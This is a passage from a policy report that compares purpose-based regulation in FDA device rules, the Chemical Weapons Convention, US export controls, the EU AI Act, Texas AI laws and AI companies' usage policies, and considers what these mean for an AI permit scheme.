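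*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments by October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-part risk assessment but asked the FDA to exclude tools that do not meet the statutory definition of a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for safety, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's job. Their doubt concerns the division of labour behind off-label use, because a chatbot that treats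 patients is both a product and something like a practitioner.

None of this settles whether a chatbot is a medical device when its maker disclaims medical use. Even an elaborate assessment for medical devices has no effect on a product that is never classified as one.

### Whether the burden should follow the claim

The main argument for regulating by intended use is that a seller's claims change what people do with a product. Someone who believes a wristband can diagnose hypertension may change their medication because of it, while someone who bought it to plan their training has less reason to. Companies that want patients to trust them with medical decisions pay for the evidence, and the rest can sell cheap and useful products without waiting. The regulator also doesn't have to examine every sensor and piece of software that might have a medical use. That is a considerable advantage with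 general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses to list.

People do not always use a product as its label says they should. The harm the FDA described in WHOOP's case came from the number on the screen, and the same number is just as dangerous under a wellness label. Wording rules can also make a product less helpful to someone with a dangerously high blood pressure reading. A wellness device may tell its wearer that seeing a professional might help, but it may not name hypertension or call the reading abnormal.

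*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, makes a similar complaint about chatbots. It argues that Americans already use them for health questions, but AI companies take a legal risk if they improve them for that purpose. Companies do have a reason to avoid such improvements, because building and testing a better diagnostic feature creates evidence of medical intent. But the group's remedy of less regulation would also remove the main reason to prove that such a feature works. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns* reports that an FDA advisory panel considered a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for depression and hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight.

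An AI permit scheme could keep the heavier burden for medical claims while setting a minimum standard that applies regardless of what the seller claims. The 2026 wellness guidance partly does this, since a wristband that shows blood pressure needs validated values whatever its seller calls it. But the seller can rely on its own testing, and the FDA does not check the results before the product goes on sale. A stricter version could require any company whose product interprets an individual's medical data to publish accuracy figures, even if it tells users not to rely on the answer.

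## Dangerous dual-use goods: the chemical weapons treaty and export licences

A wristband that shows blood pressure can fall outside medical device law if its seller gives it no medical purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. The chemical's type and quantity must also fit that purpose, so stating one is not enough.

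The Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, monitors whether they comply. American export law applies a related test to ordinary goods, including computer chips, based on what the foreign buyer will do with them.

### A weapon unless the purpose is permitted

Article II, reproduced in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless their intended purpose is a permitted one, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

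- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals, for example testing gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The definition applies to each component separately. A tank of precursor is a chemical weapon if a government produced it to make weapons, even if nobody has filled a shell. The treaty can therefore apply well before anyone is hurt, whereas the courts in the Google and ROSS cases ruled years after the copying.

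The criterion also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, such as epibatidine, a toxin that originally comes from a frog. Laboratories have made it while looking for new painkillers, which is lawful. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died after being poisoned with it. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General responded that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

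### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

Governments had struggled with this problem since the First World War. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a post about the history of chemical disarmament on the blog The Trench, describes a committee of experts at the Washington Naval Conference in 1922. They concluded that states could not restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because several had growing peacetime uses. They also thought states could not prohibit research into new ones. The only practical limit they saw was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians.

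The diplomats overruled them and agreed to ban gas warfare altogether, but that treaty failed. League of Nations committees then spent years working out how to separate legitimate from prohibited uses of the same chemical. The general purpose criterion first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s. The Trench argues that the earlier talks made little progress partly because the negotiators had not decided whether to control battlefield use, stockpiles or production capacity.

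Ralf Trapp, an OPCW official, explains the modern drafters' reasoning in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Chemical weapons work by being toxic, but toxicity was a poor basis for defining them. Chlorine and phosgene are basic materials of the chemical industry, and armies have used both as weapons. Banning them would have shut down ordinary factories, but omitting them from a list of banned chemicals would have let states stockpile them for war.

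The other reason was secrecy. During the negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing new agents, and the drafters had to allow for weapons that no government had admitted to having. A closed list could have covered only the chemicals they knew about. The general criterion also covers compounds discovered later, so the treaty would not need amending to cover one designed by an AI system.

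### Quantity as evidence of purpose

If a government declares that a laboratory tests gas masks, it will struggle to explain why the laboratory holds enough of a chemical to supply an army. The type of chemical can be just as revealing if the declared purpose is commercial and nobody buys the product. A stockpile is harder to explain away than advertising, which made up much of the evidence against ROSS and WHOOP and which a company can quickly rewrite.

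The treaty gives figures for this in a few places. For example, its definition of a weapons production facility includes plants making a chemical that could be used as a weapon, if the country's permitted uses require no more than one tonne of it a year. Where the treaty gives no figure, the judgment depends on knowing how much a legitimate user would need.

The quantity of a chemical is better evidence against a stated purpose than for it. A factory that uses thousands of tonnes could divert a small amount without its total looking odd. A murderer may need too little for any stock figure to look suspicious, and then the main evidence is the use itself.

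### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Nobody can inspect every toxic chemical, so the Convention has three lists, called schedules, that direct routine monitoring. The ban also applies to unlisted chemicals. The criteria in the table come from the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The trade rules come from the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, and the inspection figures are those the Director-General gave in March 2026.

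| Category | Chemicals covered | Exports to states outside the treaty | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | Forbidden | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Usable for making weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large commercial production | Forbidden | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Usable for making weapons, with significant legitimate uses and large commercial production | Allowed with an end-use certificate and a pledge not to pass them on | 10 |
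| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals made in bulk | No rule under the schedules | 130 |

Each government collects data from its companies and laboratories and declares it to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain must forecast its work with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins and report its actual work within 90 days of the year's end. A holder of an AI use permit could file a similar forecast, which the authority could compare with later records.

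OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are complete and accurate. These visits are cooperative, not investigative. How much of industry to cover was one of the hardest questions in the negotiations, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), in which the chairman explained his compromises. Some delegations wanted "deep and narrow" inspections, some wanted "broad and shallow" ones, and others wanted to cover only the scheduled chemicals.

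The chairman doubted that anyone could settle such practical questions in advance. His draft required declarations from plant sites making more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, but delayed inspections until the treaty's fourth year so that members could first learn from experience. This order seems sensible for AI too, because a regulator that has collected a few years of declarations will know much better which deployments are worth inspecting.

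By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It completed 200 in 2025 and plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. But the Director-General warned in March that the 2026 plan might not be feasible, because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. The organisation is also short of money. Members paid their contributions so late in 2025 that it had used up its reserve fund by October, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

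The treaty provides challenge inspections for serious suspicions. Any member can demand one at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member has ever requested one.

Syria's case suggests that the routine system does not work well enough to make challenge inspections unnecessary. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. But the declaration was false, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW now thinks that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, and 19 of the 26 problems it found in Syria's declarations remain unresolved. Other OPCW teams investigated Syria for years, so a challenge inspection was not the only option. Still,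 checking declarations is a poor way to find what a government has left out, and members seem reluctant to accuse one another formally.

The treaty binds states, so each state needs its own laws to punish people and companies. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that 131 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures. Another 36 had partial laws, and 26 had none or had not reported any. The OPCW is drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help small chemical suppliers avoid selling to people with illicit purposes.

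### Chlorine and tear gas

Chlorine is the best-known weak point in the monitoring. The treaty clearly forbids using it to hurt people, and the OPCW notes that attackers have done so recently. But chlorine is not on any schedule, and the rule for other production facilities covers organic chemicals, which chlorine is not. Adding it to the schedules would subject a huge number of legitimate users to monitoring, and the quantities are so large that inspectors would probably not notice a small diversion. Preventing misuse therefore depends mainly on national measures, such as site security and checks on buyers.

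Law enforcement is a harder problem because the treaty permits it. Police may use tear gas and other riot control agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. The negotiators came close to agreement on this only in the last week before the chairman presented his draft. Some feared that "non-lethal" agents would otherwise become a new class of weapon that nobody could clearly distinguish from the old ones.

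A member must declare the name and chemical identity of each riot control agent it holds, but it does not have to declare the amount or accept regular inspections of its stocks. The Director-General told members in November 2025 that the OPCW therefore cannot verify that these chemicals are used only for riot control. The matter is urgent in Ukraine, where three OPCW reports confirmed tear gas in samples from the front line but did not identify who had used it.

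Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argued that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical under Article II and so has to meet the general purpose criterion. On that reading, a police stockpile must be of a type and size that fits policing. This seems right from the text, but the requirement is hard to enforce. Purpose is most disputed for these agents, and nobody has to report the size of the stockpile, which is the treaty's best outside evidence of purpose.

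In 2021, members of the chemical weapons treaty interpreted its law enforcement exception to exclude spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. A permit authority for AI would need a similar power to clarify a permitted purpose once people began to interpret it too broadly.

### What an American exporter has to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence often depends on the item and the destination. Part 744 of the export regulations (15 CFR) adds licence requirements based on what the buyer will do with the item (end-use controls) and who the buyer is (end-user controls).

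BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* gives the example of an exporter who knows that an item will help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The exporter needs a licence to send it anywhere in the world, even if the item is otherwise free of controls. Some rules also apply to Americans who support a weapons programme without exporting anything. This is a useful precedent for AI because much of what AI companies sell is a service.

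The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, along with certainty, and they allow officials to infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a company can generally rely on what the customer says if nothing looks suspicious. If there is a "red flag", it must inquire, and if the answers do not resolve the problem, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS, for instance by applying for a licence.

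A company cannot protect itself by avoiding information about how a customer will use its goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a warning in a salesperson's inbox may be enough to make the company liable.

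Many red flags are mismatches of type or quantity, much like those that matter under the Convention. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Another example is an order for enough parts to service a hundred military items in a country that has only two. For chips, the red flags include a factory ordering equipment too advanced for its stated production, and a new customer whose senior managers also work for a company under restrictions.

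Export rules place more responsibility on suppliers than the Google ruling did. The Second Circuit did not hold Google liable for the speculative chance that a library might misuse its scans. An exporter isn't responsible for every speculative misuse either, but it must act on warning signs. The same duty would be reasonable for a company that supplies an AI model to a permit holder, because the supplier often sees how customers use its product long before a regulator does.

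### Lists, notices and later checks

BIS makes some judgments itself instead of leaving them to the exporter. Its Entity List names organisations and people that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them the items that BIS specifies. BIS can also tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of misuse or diversion is too high. Such a notice is quicker than writing a general rule, and it removes any argument about what the company knew. But competitors may not learn that the government considers the same sale dangerous.

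The Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Before shipping them goods that need no licence, an exporter must get a signed statement in which the buyer describes the end use and agrees to cooperate with later checks. American officials can then visit to see whether the goods are where they should be. The statement proves little by itself, but it gives officials a specific claim to test and makes it harder for the buyer to say they misunderstood.

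Shell companies are a persistent problem for export-control lists. In September 2025 BIS added a red flag requiring exporters to determine what share of a foreign customer was owned by companies on these lists, or to seek a licence if they could not. In November it suspended the requirement for a year.

Most licence applications succeed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had handled 37,943 applications in the 2023 fiscal year, taking 38 days on average and refusing about 2 percent. These figures cover all its export licences, not just those that depend on end use. By the time of the report, turmoil at the agency had left thousands of applications waiting. Licensing can restrict exports even when few applications are refused, because exporters may avoid applying for sales they expect BIS to block, and BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants.

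### Smuggled AI chips

False end-use information can defeat these controls, as shown by a case announced by the US Justice Department in December 2025. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences involving Nvidia's H100 and H200, two powerful chips for training and running AI models. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips, and they falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and that some were going to China.

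In the same announcement, prosecutors alleged that intermediaries in a related scheme bought chips by claiming the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and prepared the chips for export.

An end-use declaration seems to be about as useful as the evidence available to check it. In the Hao Global scheme, the declared destination was easy to fake, but other evidence was not. Investigators found that more than $50 million of the scheme's money had come from China, and the chips had to pass through warehouses and ports, where officials could seize them.

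### What can be counted when the product is AI

Chips are fairly well suited to this kind of control. They are expensive, few companies make the best ones, and an inspector can compare the machines in a data centre with the sales records. But finding the chips in the right building does not prove how they are used. The owner may rent them over the internet to a customer who would not have been allowed to buy them.

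BIS has tried to deal with part of this problem. One of its red flags applies when a cloud company helps train a powerful AI model for a customer based outside a group of approved countries, because the customer might send the model's weights abroad without a licence. However, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that introduced this control on weights.

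A company that runs a model on its own servers can count every query, but the total is much less informative than the tonnage of a chemical. A shop's customer service system may answer millions of harmless questions, while a single answer could help someone make a weapon. The type of query is better evidence. If a hospital has a permit to use a model on a few hundred scans a day and its account starts sending thousands of requests about breaking into computer networks, the mismatch is as plain as the bakery's order for lasers. The company can notice this only if it is allowed to look at the traffic, which may contain confidential patient data.

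Copied model weights are the hardest case for inspectors. Diverting chemicals from a factory reduces its stock, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds one authorised copy cannot tell whether there are others. Export law can apply to models as well as chips, as the 2026 restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed, but a legal control does not reveal copies. Officials could look for the chips instead, because running a large model for many users still takes a lot of hardware. This would help less against a small group that needs the model for only one task.

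## AI statutes that sort systems by purpose: the EU AI Act and Texas

Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a system's purpose comes mainly from what its provider writes about it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The Act bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most others largely alone. Texas legislators considered a law with similar duties in 2025, then passed one that depends mainly on intent.

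### How Europe determines a system's purpose

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence of that purpose is what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The FDA looks at similar evidence for medical products, but it can also consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, which the European definition does not mention.

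A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. The examples in the table are based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Area in Annex III | Example of a high-risk use |
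|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Protecting the safety of a water supply |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a university |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants |
| Essential services | Scoring people for credit |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
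| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges |

The list is exhaustive, though the European Commission can amend it. The Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether Annex III covers a system, so a simple system that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while a much more powerful one that recommends films is not. Having a person approve every output doesn't change whether a system is covered, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, along with risk management, data quality, accuracy and documentation.

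Providers must meet these duties before they sell the system, but they do not need a licence. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A company can therefore sell a tool for ranking job applicants without official approval for that use.

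### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from high-risk status, even though Annex III covers its purpose, if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
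4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions an official will need.

These tasks are not supposed to materially influence the decision. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, and nobody separately assesses how much harm the system could do. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work.

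The European Commission interprets the four conditions narrowly. A system for processing visa applications may put documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not label documents "useful" or "less useful". This seems right, because a busy official will probably start with the documents labeled "useful". A provider also cannot split a hiring tool into small modules and claim an exemption for each one. If the modules together influence the decision, the Commission treats them as a single system. It applies the same reasoning to groups of AI agents.

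A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for those written reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But a provider that believes Annex III does not cover its system at all has nothing to register. The database will therefore help authorities find wrongly claimed exemptions, but not systems whose providers overlooked or ignored Annex III.

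### Same technique, different law

A bank can use AI on a loan applicant's financial records to predict whether they will repay, or to detect forged documents and suspicious patterns. Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies the first use as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission says that fraud detection must be the system's main intended use for the exception to apply, and that such a system remains outside the credit-scoring category even if the bank also uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

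That addition looks too generous. A high fraud score can lead a lender to refuse a loan just as a low credit score can, and it may be equally hard for the applicant to challenge. The addition also fits poorly with the Commission's approach of assessing modules by their combined influence on the decision.

The classification also depends on the type of credit. Scoring someone for a mortgage is high-risk, but scoring them for a premium credit card or a holiday loan is not, because the Commission does not consider those services essential. The same model could be high-risk or not, depending on which product the provider designed it for. To avoid the high-risk classification, the provider has to show that it intends the system only for non-essential services.

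The EU AI Act's rules on inferring emotions depend on where and why a system is used. The Act has banned the practice in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). Medical and safety uses are exempt from the ban but normally count as high-risk.

| What the system does | Status under the emotion rules |
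|---|---|
| Infers workers' emotions from their voices to help manage them | Banned |
| Infers workers' emotions from their faces for a genuine safety reason | High-risk |
| Infers customers' anger from their voices to transfer them to a human agent | High-risk |
| Detects that a driver is falling asleep | Not covered, as fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers a writer's mood from typed text | Not covered, as the text is not biometric data |

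In a call centre, one recording contains both the customer's voice and the worker's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds that the Commission, in its guidance on banned practices, deals with such overlaps only briefly, asking that "no employees are being tracked and there are sufficient safeguards". The problem had already come up under data protection law in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, stressing that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinates.

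An employer could try to present a management purpose as a safety one, for instance by claiming to monitor anger to prevent fights. The Commission's guidance makes this harder. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and general monitoring for stress or burnout does not count as medical use. The employer must show an explicit need and may not reuse the data for anything else. The restriction on reuse is probably the most useful condition for a permit scheme to copy, because an employer with a genuine safety purpose loses little by accepting it.

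The purpose test is less clear for products with a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that transcribes meetings and can also infer the participants' emotions. Its main purpose is lawful, but it is uncertain whether the ban covers the emotion inference.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. If a retailer buys a general writing assistant that is not high-risk and adapts it to rank job applicants, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then do the testing and documentation that a specialist supplier would otherwise have done.

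The original provider is no longer responsible as the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the new provider. The European Union specified in its 2026 amendments that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

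Suppliers therefore have a reason to forbid high-risk uses in their terms. A customer that ignores the ban takes on all the provider's duties, with no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is reasonable if the supplier tries to prevent those uses, but much less so if it sells to the customer while avoiding finding out how the customer uses the system. American exporters cannot protect themselves by "self-blinding" in this way, and a similar rule would improve Article 25.

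It is also unclear how much a customer has to do to change a system's purpose. Building a recruitment product on top of a chatbot seems to be enough, but a manager who pastes three CVs into the chatbot and asks for an opinion has not modified anything in the ordinary sense. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Why general-purpose models have their own rules

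A provider can truthfully say that its general-purpose system is for almost anything. The European Commission proposes to treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its materials, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling out a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

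The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this "may set a high bar", because many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The Commission's approach is almost the reverse of the FDA's policy on wellness products, under which a seller can often avoid regulation by making no medical claims.

The Commission's position makes sense as policy, but its legal basis is less secure. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, so it is awkward to infer a provider's purpose from what customers will foreseeably do. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

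A rule about systems also does not cover the developer of a model that other companies build on. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must generally keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

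The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

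The compute threshold accounts for risks that are present however a model is used. If a model can help someone write a computer virus, it can still do so when a school adopts it for tutoring, and the school can do little about it. The developer can test for this ability once, before it knows who the customers will be. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it in advance, whereas a list of future purposes would be mostly guesswork.

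If a hospital or an employer builds a system on one of these models, that system is still subject to Annex III and the bans. The Act therefore applies a model-based test to the developer and a use-based test to the finished product, even when one company makes both.

The European Union's 2026 amendments add a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban combines purpose with other tests. It prohibits the sale of a system if generating such material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for the forbidden purpose.

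This division fits the evidence each party can control. A company that offers a general image generator can test whether its filters work, so an innocent purpose does not excuse it from testing them. A user may not know how well the filters work, and the European Union does not hold users responsible for producing such an image by accident. A permit scheme could divide responsibility for other serious misuse in the same way, requiring safeguards from the supplier and a lawful purpose from the user.

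### Delays, guidance and missing figures

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI by more than a year for the uses listed in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
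| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply generally do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change. A company could therefore keep selling an older hiring tool for years after 2027 without meeting the rules, as long as it did not change the design significantly. That gives it a reason to postpone improvements that might make the tool safer.

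The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". It does not say how heavy the burden was or what companies had expected. Because the high-risk duties do not yet apply, there is no enforcement record to show how often providers misclassify their systems. For now, any estimate would have to rely on forecasts or on asking companies how they would classify their systems.

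The length and lateness of the Commission's guidance suggest that classification is difficult. The Act required the guidance by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May, and the part on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages. Consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Many of the Commission's examples are helpful, but a small company may need a lawyer to tell which ones its product resembles.

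### HB 1709 and the job advertisement

Ball and Ramakrishnan think Texas House Bill 1709 might have required an impact assessment when a small business advertised a job on social media. They think the bill's duties could conceivably also apply to a small business that used a language model to help draft the job description. They report that at least a dozen states have considered bills with the same basic framework.

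The advertisement example fails as they tell it because the bill exempted small businesses from the duties on users, as they note in their own summary. The example works better with a large employer, but the result is still uncertain. The bill as introduced covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, and it appears to have defined that as a factor that outweighs all the others. If the relevant decision is whom to hire, the platform's choice of audience would rarely meet that test.

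If choosing who sees the advertisement is a decision about access to employment, the algorithm is almost the only factor in it. But the employer could then argue that the platform was the one using the AI system. The text seems to allow Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading without requiring it. Their second example is weaker, since a reworded job description will seldom determine who gets the job. They hedge both examples, but they also warn that an employer would have had to rely on judges to reject such readings. That criticism is fair, because legal uncertainty costs money even for companies that would eventually win.

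Regulating job advertisements can make sense because if a platform shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, women lose an opportunity without anyone having rejected them. Annex III of the EU's Act covers AI that places targeted job advertisements. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider that offers a system for this purpose, and an employer that only posts a vacancy has much less to do. Naming the use and its provider avoids much of the confusion that the Texas wording would have caused.

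### HB 149 and proof of intent

The governor of Texas signed House Bill 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced HB 1709's approach and dropped the requirement for private companies to write impact assessments. Its main prohibitions for private companies depend on intent, but some of its rules for public bodies do not, such as a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

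The law forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Two other prohibitions are narrower. One applies only if the developer's *sole* intent is to violate people's constitutional rights, and the other only if the *sole* intent is to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

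Suppose a large company's hiring software rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. Under HB 1709, the company would have needed an impact assessment before anyone complained, and the state could have proved a violation by showing that the company had not done one. HB 149 instead requires the state to prove that the company intended to discriminate. It specifies that a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself.

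Intent is especially hard to prove when a system has learned from data. The software may have picked up the pattern from years of past hiring decisions without anyone wanting it to, and there may be no email or design document showing a motive. The case against the company is stronger if it discovers the disparity and keeps using the software, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

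Complying with Texas's HB 149, the narrower law, costs less because an employer that buys hiring software for ordinary recruitment does not have to classify it or file anything. Workers also keep their rights under older federal employment law, where statistical disparities can support a claim. But intentional discrimination was already illegal, so HB 149's ban on it mostly repeats an existing conduct rule for cases that involve AI. The ban does little to reveal systems that cause harm their owners did not intend.

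The word "sole" matters most for general-purpose systems. A company that sells an image generator for many purposes would fall outside the Texas ban on systems for producing abuse material, however easily users obtained such images. The EU's amended ban could apply to the same company because its safeguards were inadequate.

Purpose tests differ considerably in how they treat mixed purposes:

| Rule | Effect of having several purposes |
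|---|---|
| EU credit scoring | One high-risk purpose makes the system high-risk |
| EU exception for fraud detection | Applies if detecting fraud is the main purpose |
| Texas ban on systems for abuse material | Applies only if this is the sole purpose |
| Japan's copyright exception for AI training | Does not apply if any part of the purpose is enjoyment |

A permit scheme for AI would need to choose one of these rules explicitly, since most applicants will have more than one purpose. The EU's credit-scoring rule is probably the best model, because a provider cannot avoid scrutiny of a high-risk purpose by adding harmless ones, but under the European Commission's draft it has to show compliance only for the high-risk purpose.

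## AI companies as licensors: usage policies, vetted access and the Pentagon dispute

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a supplier can avoid some duties by forbidding customers to turn its system into a high-risk one. AI companies also restrict uses for their own reasons, and in that sense private companies already license AI by use. Their usage policies, or acceptable use policies, list what customers may not do with a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests that break the policy and close the accounts that send them.

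Usage policies often contain purpose tests. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for "cyber abuse", which includes dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Under that rule, a tester hired by a bank may write code that exploits a flaw in the bank's software, but a thief may not write the same code.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of this control, because the model then runs on other people's computers. Some developers attach a behavioural-use licence, which lets people copy and modify the model but forbids certain uses. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) counted licences on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Of almost 650,000 models with a licence, 12.1 percent had behavioural clauses and 61.5 percent had an ordinary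 open-source licence.

The researchers also ran a free tool for writing such licences, which people used to create just over 300 in 14 months. Users often chose clauses against disinformation, but fewer chose clauses about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and his co-authors suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm, though this is probably easier now that armies use language models.

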